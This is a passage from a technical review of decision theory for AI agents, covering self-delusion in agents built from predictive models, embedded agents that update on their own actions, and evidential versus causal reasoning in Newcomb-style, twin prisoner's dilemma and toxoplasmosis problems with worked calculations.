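Another way to turn a predictor into an agent is to train it on records of people's actions and their outcomes. The agent then conditions on the outcome it wants, such as a high total reward, and takes the action that people probably took when they got that outcome. Ortega and colleagues argue that this is also self-delusion. The agent chooses the goal itself, so its choice is not evidence about the hidden state, but conditioning on the goal treats it as evidence.

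Suppose the records come from people who flipped a coin to decide whether to go sailing, without knowing whether the sea would be calm or stormy. Both were equally likely. Sailing was worth 10 in a calm sea and −20 in a storm, and staying at home was worth 1. Everyone who got 10 had sailed in a calm sea, so an agent that conditions on getting 10 will be certain that the sea is calm and will always sail, getting −5 on average.

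Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a related mistake, in which the agent is wrong about its own future actions. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from records of players who choose at random. Most of those who start with a diamond later choose a heart and lose, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that conditions on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then always choose the other two diamonds. It wins two-thirds of its games, but would win all of them if it always started with a diamond.

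As a remedy, Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own games. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5. They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the agent can see the state of the game, the game is finite and the original players gave every action a nonzero probability. They also tried it on noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. For a model conditioned on winning, two rounds of retraining raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second.

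### Training a model to intervene

A network trained on an expert's records learns to condition on past actions, because in the records the expert chose them. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches it to intervene. In each practice task, the expert knows the hidden state and the agent does not. At every step:

1. The agent gives a probability for each action that the expert might take.
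2. The agent draws its own action from these probabilities and carries it out.
3. The expert says what it would have done at that point. The agent's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's answer.
4. The environment returns an observation, and the agent pays a similar penalty according to how probable it thought that observation was.

Ortega and colleagues call the third step counterfactual teaching, because nobody carries out the expert's answer, and the fourth step factual teaching.

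In a version of the box problem, the agent points to a box, then points again, before finding out what is inside. In the records, the expert points to the same box both times, so a network trained on them would learn to repeat its first choice with certainty. With counterfactual teaching, the agent's first choice is a blind guess. The expert then disagrees with it half the time, so the agent learns the correct probability of 1/2.

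The paper proves that an agent which minimises these penalties will intervene on its past actions and condition on its observations, but it does not train a network this way. The method also requires an expert who can answer in any situation the agent gets into. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because a recording does not show what would have happened after an action the expert did not take. Collecting more recordings does not help, because one that contains that action might have a different hidden state. The paper leaves this as an open problem.

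Retraining an agent on its own attempts does not need an expert. Douglas and colleagues tested it with a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting fifteen switches to a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were always the same and the last five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so whenever they flipped one of the last five switches, they were right. A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned from these experts. It had to guess the last five switches, but it predicted success as if it knew them. Further training on its own attempts, including the failures, removed most of this false confidence, and a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of correct solutions hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model still had no way to know the random digits.

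### Tests on language models

A language model conditions on all the text so far, whether it wrote that text or someone else did. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers, even though the customer has told it that the menu is tacos. Douglas and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model lacks the information to identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model treats Maxwell as the author in everything it writes afterwards.

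*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found behaviour of this kind in language models tested on bandits with ten arms. The small model Gemma2 2B became more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the context, even if its rewards were low, as the conditioning agent did in the five-arm example. The larger Gemma2 27B did not do this, but it stuck too closely to whichever action had given the highest rewards so far. The paper suggests that the small model's behaviour comes from supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. However, a model that merely copied frequent words would behave the same way without inferring anything from its actions.

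*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failures in which an agent's earlier mistakes led to later ones, such as when it misjudged its progress because of what it had written before. A manual analysis found a similar pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). The paper warns that judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is subjective.

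*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence. One version said that another look at the grid showed the model's second choice was the correct move. This shifted the model's preference towards that move, although the model had observed nothing new. Control sentences indicated that the shift was caused by the sentence's content, not simply by the extra text.

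Such a shift is sometimes reasonable. Meulemans and colleagues point out that explicit reasoning gives a model no new information but more computation, which an imperfect model can use. A model that has worked something out in an earlier sentence can sensibly rely on the result. It has no such reason to rely on a name it picked at random, because the choice involved no such work. None of these experiments separates the two cases or compares an ordinary model with one trained to intervene, so they don't establish how often language models fail because of self-delusion.

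### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent, whose hypotheses cover its own actions as well as its observations, calls for a different update. Each hypothesis is a universe, λ. The agent has a weight w(λ) for each universe, and ρ is the weighted average of their predictions. After history h, the agent updates its weights twice at each step, once when it acts and once when it observes:

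- w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)
- w(λ | h a e) = w(λ | h a) · λ(e | h a) / ρ(e | h a)

An ordinary learning agent makes only the second update. The first contains λ(a | h), the kind of factor that Ortega and colleagues remove.

To choose a policy, the agent keeps ρ's predictions of observations but replaces its predictions of its own actions with the policy it is considering. Each history then has probability

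∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · ρ(eₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ)

and the embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under these probabilities. Since ρ(eₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ) already includes the update on the action, this is a form of evidential decision theory.

The theory needs two conditions. The first, a grain of uncertainty, is that ρ gives every possible history and action a positive probability. Otherwise the agent might have to condition on something it considers impossible, as happened with the frog. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition.

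The second condition, a grain of truth, is that ρ gives every history at least some fixed fraction of its probability in the true universe. This holds if the agent's prior gives the true universe positive weight. The agent's predictions, including those of its own actions, then converge to the truth with probability one. The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe can therefore change which universe is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable priors exist, but the agents that use them are incomputable.

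Wyeth and Hutter study a similar agent that lacks a grain of truth because its own policy is not among its hypotheses. They show that in an environment that returns each action as the next observation, there are sequences of actions for which the agent never reliably learns this rule. No computer program could produce these sequences, and it is unknown whether the agent itself ever would. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they always add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment that a program can compute.

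### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The main argument for updating on one's own actions is that it lets an agent take account of others who think as it does. Two AI agents might run the same model, for example. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows this. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
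| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. But the copy will make the same choice as the agent, so an agent that conditions on its own action expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that are copies but do not know it. Each agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over policies. They play repeatedly, but each agent cares only about the current round. Let c be the chance that an independent opponent cooperates. The expected payoffs are

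- cooperate: 2 × (α + (1 − α)c)
- defect: 1 + 2 × (1 − α)c

so cooperating is better if α is more than 1/2.

If α starts at 0.3, both agents defect in the first round. Each then sees that the other made the same choice, which is evidence that they are copies. Suppose that, against a player who defects, a policy drawn from the prior defects in the first round with probability 0.5 and in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.3. Each agent's probability that the other is a copy then rises to 0.46 after one round and 0.59 after two, and they cooperate from the third round on. But the agents defect forever, although they are identical, if α starts at or below m / (1 + m), where m is the prior probability of a policy that always defects against a defector. If m is 0.2, for example, α must start above 1/6 for them ever to cooperate.

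The agent gets evidence about whether it faces a copy by comparing the other agent's actions with its own. The other agent defects twice with probability 0.3 whether or not it is a copy. An agent that removed the factors for its own past actions would therefore keep its probability of facing a copy at 0.3.

Cooperation does not prove that an agent reasons evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary agent can learn to cooperate if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its actions. This agent falsely believes that cooperating will cause the other agent to cooperate, but nothing it observes contradicts the belief.

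### Evidence against ever trying something

Updating on one's own actions can also discourage an agent from finding out something useful. Suppose an agent must choose once between a left path that gives a reward of 0.5 and a right path whose reward is uncertain. It is 99% confident that it lives in a universe where the right path gives a reward of 1 and it goes right one time in a thousand. It assigns the remaining 1% to a universe where the right path gives no reward and it goes right 999 times in a thousand. Going right would raise the probability of the second universe from 1% to about 91%, so the expected reward would be 0.09. The agent therefore goes left, even though it is 99% sure that the right path is better. An agent that intervened on its action would go right and expect a reward of 0.99.

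Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, there are beliefs that make the policy a best response and that the agent's observations never contradict. An ordinary agent with such beliefs would have to think that the right-hand path itself was likely to be bad, whereas an embedded agent need only think that taking it would be a bad sign. Thompson sampling might help an embedded agent escape these beliefs, but random experiments can also do permanent harm, and the paper leaves the problem open.

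### Whose behaviour does the factor describe?

The factor P(a | s) describes different things in the two papers, which is why their instructions about it seem opposite. In the prize-or-frog problem, it describes the expert, who knew where the prize was, while the agent chose by coin flip. In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, it describes the agent itself.

An embedded agent that understood its own situation would not delude itself about the boxes. If it knows that it chooses by flipping a coin, then λ(a | h) is 1/2 wherever the prize is, so the factor cancels and the agent's belief stays at 1/2. Conditioning with the correct factor gives the same result as intervening.

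An agent that is unsure whether it is an expert or is guessing can still make the mistake for a while. Suppose it faces a new pair of boxes each time, and starts out 90% confident that it is an expert and 10% confident that it is guessing. When it opens a box, it expects the prize with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The first time it finds a frog instead of the prize, it rules out being an expert, and after that it updates correctly. It recovers because its hypotheses included the true one, that it was guessing, which a model trained only on experts may lack.

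The man who noticed that he had switched on every lamp was right to treat this as evidence about his eyesight, because his eyesight had affected what he did. If he had been copying a neighbour's routine, the lamps would have been evidence about the neighbour's eyesight. For actions it has already taken, an agent should therefore use the factor that describes how it chose them. Ortega and colleagues' rule of always treating actions as interventions is right for an agent that imitates an expert without knowing what the expert knew. The rule discards evidence if the agent's own actions depend on something the agent cannot see, such as a program it shares with another agent.

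Meulemans and colleagues argue that intervention makes sense only for an agent outside the system it is modelling, because an embedded agent's choice is one more event in the universe and is not set from outside. They add a practical reason, that current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. Neither argument shows that a correlation without any causal effect is a reason to act. A causal decision theorist can accept everything the embedded agent believes about its twin, including that the two will make the same choice, and still defect because defecting yields 1 more whatever the twin does.

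## How do causal and evidential decision theory extend to many steps?

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to decide whether to treat only its next action as evidence, all of its future actions, or none of them. Everitt and colleagues defined a decision theory for each option and compared them on variants of two standard problems. They found that evidential decision theory extends to many steps in two natural ways, which can lead to different choices, but that causal decision theory extends in only one. The proof of the causal result is short and leaves causal theories more room to differ than it first seems.

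### A model that includes the agent

The model extends the graph of hidden state, action and observation to many steps. Here the hidden state s holds facts about the agent itself, such as whether it has a parasite or what a predictor has concluded about it. The hidden state can affect every action and observation, and each action and observation can affect everything that comes later. The agent's model, μ, gives a hidden state and a history the joint probability

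μ(s, hₜ) = μ(s) · ∏ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ₋₁) · μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢ₋₁aᵢ)

where the product runs over steps 1 to t. The factor μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ₋₁) is the agent's belief about its own behaviour, that is, how likely it would be to act this way if s were true. This belief is not the agent's policy. The policy names a single action after each history, but the model has to leave every action some chance so that the agent can condition on it. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch and assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter for the decision.

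The agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps and cares about the sum of the utilities of its observations over that lifetime. A policy is time consistent if, after every history, its action is the best one available, given that the agent will follow the policy from there on. An agent whose plan is not time consistent will change its mind partway through. An agent that always plans exactly ten steps ahead can be inconsistent in this way, because the last step it considers moves one step later each time it acts. A fixed lifetime removes that source of inconsistency. Under each of the three theories, the agent should adopt a policy that is time consistent by that theory's own measure of value.

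### Three value functions

Let V(h a) be the value of taking action a after history h and then following policy π, and let V(h) be the value of taking the action that π prescribes after h. Anything after step m has value zero. The three theories are

- action-evidential: V(h a) = Σ μ(e | h a) · [u(e) + V(h a e)]
- policy-evidential: V(h a) = Σ μ(e | h a, π) · [u(e) + V(h a e)]
- causal: V(h a) = Σ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h a e)]

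with each sum over the possible next observations. The formulas are recursive. To value a policy, the agent starts from the last step and works backwards.

The three agents differ only in the probability they assign to the next observation. An action-evidential agent conditions on the action it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on the rest of its policy π, so it discards every history in which it would later depart from π. Everitt and colleagues describe the first as updating on "what I do next" and the second as updating on "the kind of agent I am". A causal agent intervenes on the next action, so it weights each hidden state by μ(s | h), its belief before acting. All three treat the actions already in h as evidence.

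### Why the causal theory does not split

A causal agent could also intervene on its whole future policy instead of just the next action. Everitt and colleagues prove that this would not change its forecast of the next observation. With two steps left and no history yet, the forecast is

P(e₁ | do(π)) = Σ μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions that π prescribes and the sum runs over s and e₂. For any given s and e₁, the probabilities of the possible second observations add up to one, so the last factor disappears. This leaves

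Σ μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) = P(e₁ | do(a₁))

With more steps, one sums over the last observation first, then the one before it, until only the next observation remains.

The same argument fails for conditioning, because the sum also contains the factor μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁), the chance that the agent would take the planned second action. This factor remains after summing over e₂ and can depend on s and e₁, so it shifts weight towards the hidden states and first observations that make the planned action likely. An intervention removes the factor, so a causal agent learns nothing from its own plans.

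### The kitten and the doctor

The toxoplasmosis problem is an updated version of a puzzle about smoking. Half the population has a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. When offered a kitten, 80% of infected people pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people, but petting does not cause the infection. Petting adds 1 to a person's utility and the illness subtracts 10.

An evidential agent conditions on its own action. If it pets the kitten, its probability of being infected is 0.8, so petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.2, so not petting is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, and the agent leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent keeps its probability of infection at 0.5 for both actions, which makes petting worth −4 and not petting −5, so it pets the kitten.

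In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If an infected agent doesn't go, it falls ill at once with probability 0.8; otherwise it meets a kitten, which it may pet, and falls ill afterwards. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten. The choice about the doctor is not evidence about the parasite.

An action-evidential agent evaluating the policy of skipping the doctor and not petting assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill at once and 0.6 to meeting a kitten. If it met a kitten and did not pet it, its probability of infection would be 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21. The policy is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3. Going to the doctor reduces utility by only 4, so the agent goes.

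A policy-evidential agent conditions on the whole policy from the start. This lowers its probability of falling ill at once from 0.4 to 10/31 and raises that of meeting a kitten to 21/31. (One line of the paper's appendix misprints 10/31 as 20/31, but the final calculation uses the correct figure.) The policy is now worth (10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5, so the agent stays at home.

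Leike and Everitt published code that computes the value of each policy under all three theories:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, pet | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |
| Skip the doctor, don't pet | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |

The causal agent also goes to the doctor, although it would pet a kitten if it met one. Each value in the last row is −10 times the agent's estimated chance of being ill, which is 0.5 for the causal agent, 0.43 for the action-evidential agent and 0.35 for the policy-evidential agent.

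The calculation for the policy-evidential agent depends on the model requiring two actions in every history, a detail unrelated to kittens. An agent that falls ill at once therefore still makes a second, meaningless choice, and the model gives each option probability 0.5. Any policy fixes this choice, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. Everitt and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that the agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as a sign of health.

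Without the meaningless choice, the agent's probability of infection would rise slightly, from 0.5 to 21/41. Ruling out the histories in which it pets a kitten removes more healthy cases than infected ones, because few infected agents get as far as meeting a kitten. Skipping the doctor without petting would then be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor too.

The explanation does hold if the agent conditions on being disposed to leave a kitten alone, whether or not it ever meets one. The probability of infection is then 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. So the policy-evidential theory depends heavily on what conditioning on a policy means. Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could make rain seem unlikely by planning to do something improbable if it rained. They answer that most such plans would not be time consistent, because the agent would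 have something better to do in the rain. That answer does not cover a meaningless choice, where every option is equally good.

### Newcomb's problem with a look inside

In another variant, an agent facing Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before it chooses. Looking costs nothing and is not evidence about the contents. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts out 50% confident that the box is full. Everitt and colleagues give these values in dollars:

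| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look, take one box ("curious one-boxer") | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

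The two evidential theories differ on the curious one-boxer. An action-evidential agent that is deciding whether to look does not yet count its later choice as evidence, so it expects to find the box full with 50% probability. A policy-evidential agent conditions on taking one box whatever it sees, so it is 99% confident that the box is full.

But the curious one-boxer's policy is not time consistent. Once the agent has seen the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If it has seen an empty box, the values are $1,000 and $0. Since the agent knows the contents, its action is no longer evidence about them, and either kind of evidential agent would take both boxes. An agent that looked would therefore follow the policy in the second row. Knowing this, both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look. By these figures, an action-evidential agent would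 pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed, and a policy-evidential agent up to $979,000.

Critics of evidential decision theory regard this as a serious flaw because the agent pays to stay ignorant of something relevant to its choice. This behavior is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent's choices are not evidence about the facts that matter. A causal agent can also refuse free information, as in Schwarz's case of the two boxes and the window, although in that case the act of looking is itself evidence. In the present case, a causal agent has no reason to avoid looking, because it will take both boxes anyway.

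### Paying for a contract

Causal agents sometimes pay to restrict their own choices. In Newcomb's problem with precommitment, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. After signing, one-boxing pays $1,000 more than two-boxing whatever is in the opaque box, so the predictor expects one-boxing and puts $1,000,000 in that box. Signing and taking one box is worth $700,000 under all three theories.

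An evidential agent refuses the contract, because it would take one box anyway and expects $990,000 without signing. A causal agent signs, because it would take both boxes if it refused, and it values that outcome at $501,000. If the predictor had already filled the boxes, signing could not affect the contents, so the causal agent would refuse.

The causal agent expects $501,000 without the contract if it thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. But it knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An onlooker with this information would expect the agent to get only $11,000. If the agent used that forecast, it would pay up to $989,000 to sign, instead of the $499,000 implied by its own value function.

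### More than one causal theory

A causal agent can assess its later choices in at least two ways: by intervention, as in Everitt and colleagues' formula, or by predicting them as an onlooker would. The proof that causal decision theory does not split into different versions is correct, but it covers only the probability of the next observation given the history so far, not how the agent should value observations further ahead.

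The formula has the strange result that a causal agent takes only one box if the money arrives a step late. Suppose the agent chooses between one box and two at step 1 and receives the contents at step 2. By step 2, the first choice is part of the history, and all three theories treat past actions as evidence. The value of the payment therefore depends on μ(s | a₁), and the agent calculates $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The paper's examples don't show this, because the first action in them is never evidence about the hidden state.

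Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* discusses a general result that explains the strange answer. Some causal theories use the probability that a state would result if the agent acted in a certain way. Once the agent learns that it has acted that way, this probability equals the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. So a causal agent of this kind that evaluates each option using the beliefs it would have after taking it assigns the same values as an evidential agent.

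A causal agent can avoid this by intervening on every action in its plan at once. It would then take both boxes even if the money came late. But after acting, it would expect $11,000 from a choice it had valued at $501,000 a moment earlier, and someone who knows this can exploit it.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which a causal agent loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so the expected loss from buying is 25 cents, and an evidential agent buys nothing.

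Suppose a causal agent currently assigns probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ to the seller having predicted that it would buy nothing, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the agent buys it for $1.

Suppose the seller has made the prediction and, a day before the sale, offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer's causal agent forecasts its own purchase as an onlooker would, expects to lose 25 cents, and pays the 20 cents. It is certain to lose money, although it could have lost nothing by turning down both offers. Everitt and colleagues' causal agent would value the next day's purchase by intervention and expect to gain at least 50 cents. It would turn down the offer to cancel, buy a box,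 and lose 25 cents on average.

### Replies on behalf of causal agents

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough. With 55% accuracy, for example, the argument would still work if she put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

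In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that a causal agent should use the beliefs it had before it began to deliberate. In the version of causal decision theory Schwarz prefers, a choice is rational only if it still seems best to the agent at the moment of choosing. Buying box 1 fails this test because deciding to buy it makes the agent think the money is in box 2. Buying nothing also fails, because deciding on that makes the agent think both boxes contain money. The agent should therefore stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the agent profits on average and has no reason to cancel.

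This reply is weaker against a seller who can foresee how the indecision ends. In that case no option is stable, and Schwarz suggests that not buying might still be better, or that the theory might give no verdict. Without a verdict, the theory would not recommend the loss, but it would not help the agent avoid it either.

Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. That box contains nothing, the next one contains $100, and the remaining one contains a bill for $100. If the agent holds A and intends to keep it, it expects $100 in B, so swapping is better. If it intends to swap, it expects a bill in A and nothing in B, so swapping is still better. A causal agent therefore pays $60 and ends up with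 an empty box, whichever box it picked first. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor has given causal agents worse boxes, as in Newcomb's problem.

Choosing a whole plan at once can also give a different result from choosing step by step. In an example from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a transparent box is empty, and an opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent may toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not, while a bet that it was wrong wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not.

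An agent that chooses step by step can take one box, bet that the prediction was right, and get $125. But an agent that has to choose a whole plan cannot settle on that plan, because given a prediction of one-boxing, it would get $175 by taking two boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. The only plan that still seems best after the agent has chosen it is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which pays $75 on average. On this version of causal decision theory, being able to choose the whole plan costs the agent $50. Schwarz attributes the loss to the prediction, because the extra control is a sign that the agent faces worse options.

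These problems all involve predictors, so they do not show that reasoning by intervention is inconsistent in general. *Subjective Causality* (2024) conjectures that agents that use causal models will be consistent over sequences of interventions and that those that use David Lewis's account of counterfactuals will lose some of that consistency, but it leaves the details to future work.

### Judging theories by their earnings

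Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by the rewards their agents receive. By that standard, causal agents do badly in the variants of Newcomb's problem, and evidential agents do badly in the toxoplasmosis problems, where petting the kitten makes people better off whether or not they are infected. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that earnings cannot decide between the theories. In Weatherson's example, a player sees the result of a coin toss and says "up" or "down". A predictor who has not seen the coin, but has predicted the player's strategy, then guesses how it landed. If the coin landed heads, "down" pays nothing, while "up" pays 40 if the predictor guesses heads and 400 if it guesses tails. Every theory therefore recommends "up" after heads. After tails, the average payoffs are

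| | Predictor expected "up" after tails | Predictor expected "down" after tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player says "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Player says "down" | 22 | 44 |

An evidential agent trusts the prediction, so it compares 34 with 44 and says "down". This reveals the result of the coin toss to the predictor. The agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. An agent that follows Gallow's version of causal decision theory adds up each row, compares 74 with 66, and says "up". If an agent says "up" after both results, the predictor has to guess, and the agent averages 127.

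Most of the difference comes from the payoff of 400, which is available only after heads. If that payoff were below 60, the evidential agent would earn more on average, although neither agent's choices would change. So which agent earns more depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the one decision on which they differ. An evidential agent that could commit itself before the prediction would also want to commit to saying "up" every time.

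Weatherson also describes a two-step game by Ian Wells in which evidential agents pay to restrict their own later choices. Arif Ahmed objected that comparing them with causal agents is unfair, because the two kinds of agent start the game with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential agent expects a full box and the causal agent expects an empty one. If the objection works, it also defeats the argument that one-boxers are rational because they leave with more money.

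### What belongs in the hidden state?

Someone who models a decision has to choose which uncertain facts to put in the hidden state and which to treat as chance events in the environment. Everitt and colleagues show that this choice can change the causal answer without changing the evidential ones.

The usual model of Newcomb's problem treats the contents of the opaque box as the hidden state. The dualistic model instead builds the correlation between the action and the contents into the environment's response to each action. Every history keeps the same probability, so both evidential theories, which use only those probabilities, give the same answers as before. But the causal agent switches to one-boxing, because the model no longer has a hidden state that an intervention could separate from the action.

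A causal decision theorist can reject the second model when everyone agrees that the money is already in the box. But in a less familiar problem, records of actions and observations may fit both models equally well. Everitt and colleagues leave open what general principle we should use to choose between the models.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that agents need causal information even where there is no predictor. Suppose a computer has a good week, meaning one without freezing, two times in three, and its owner does not know how to repair it. The owner may believe that leaving it alone will not change the chance of a good week and that tinkering would lower it. These two beliefs are enough to justify leaving it alone. But an evidential agent that gives tinkering a nonzero probability cannot hold both, because its overall probability of a good week is a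 weighted average over what it might do. If tinkering would lower the chance to 0.4, and the owner is 10% likely to tinker, the average is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64. Leaving the computer alone then raises the chance from 0.64 to 0.67 instead of leaving it unchanged.

An evidentialist can accept this, since 0.64 is a sensible forecast for a computer whose owner might tinker with it, and the evidential agent still leaves it alone. Vassend objects that the agent would then need beliefs about its own future actions before it could form any belief about the computer. Vassend adds that if evidentialists can use causal reasoning to choose conditional probabilities, their theory no longer differs from causal decision theory. The argument therefore shows that evidential agents need causal knowledge to work out that the computer's past record is evidence of what will happen if they leave it alone,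 but it doesn't show that they make a bad decision.

### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists argue that their theory, properly applied, agrees with causal decision theory. According to the tickle defence, a hidden state can influence a rational agent's choice only through something the agent can notice, such as an urge. Once the agent has noticed it, the action provides no further evidence about the hidden state.

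For example, suppose 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel an urge to pet the kitten, and people nearly always act on it. An agent that notices the urge has a 0.8 probability of being infected whether or not it pets the kitten. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting −8. For an agent with no urge, petting is worth −1 and not petting −2. An evidential agent therefore pets the kitten in both cases, as a causal agent would. In the sequential problem, if the agent could notice the urge before deciding about the doctor, it would go if it felt the urge and stay home otherwise.

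The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has such a signal, because it can know the beliefs and desires that determine its choices. David Lewis replied that this argument covers only agents with full self-knowledge, and that decision theory should also guide agents that cannot tell exactly what they believe and want.

Brian Skyrms raised a different difficulty by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. An undecided evidential agent in Newcomb's problem first leans towards one-boxing, because its choice is still strong evidence about the box. As it becomes surer of what it will do, its choice becomes weaker evidence. The agent prefers one-boxing only while the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. When the difference falls to 0.001, the agent values both options equally and its deliberation stops,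 leaving it nearly certain to take one box but never entirely decided.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption of Skyrms's model, in which the evidence fades only as the agent becomes more certain of its choice. In Huttegger's model, the evidence keeps fading for as long as the agent examines its own beliefs and desires, even if the options are tied. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but it passes the point where Skyrms's agent stopped, then reverses and becomes certain to take both boxes. Huttegger argues that a tie is no reason to stop thinking while the choice is still evidence about the box, because there may be more to learn.

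This reconciliation works for agents that act with what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that they choose based only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they accept. Huttegger grants that it can fail if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. Everitt and colleagues' model allows for this, because its hidden state contains facts about the agent that the agent cannot discover by introspection. Even after such an agent has examined its urges at length, its choice may still give it new information about the box.

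## What happens when the environment responds to the policy itself?

A company tests a self-driving car by having it choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers cannot tell which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving does better, because it prevents enough accidents to justify the extra time. The company then makes all its cars drive carefully every day. Once other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they cut them off more often. Journeys become much slower than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

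In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) use this example to introduce environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. They prove that many standard learning agents cannot settle on the best policy in some of these environments, and cannot settle on any policy in others.

### How the product formula changes

A Newcomblike decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In each state the agent draws an action from its policy. The next state and the reward can then depend on the current state, the action and the whole policy. In the notation for histories,

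P(h | π, μ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · μ(eₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ, π)

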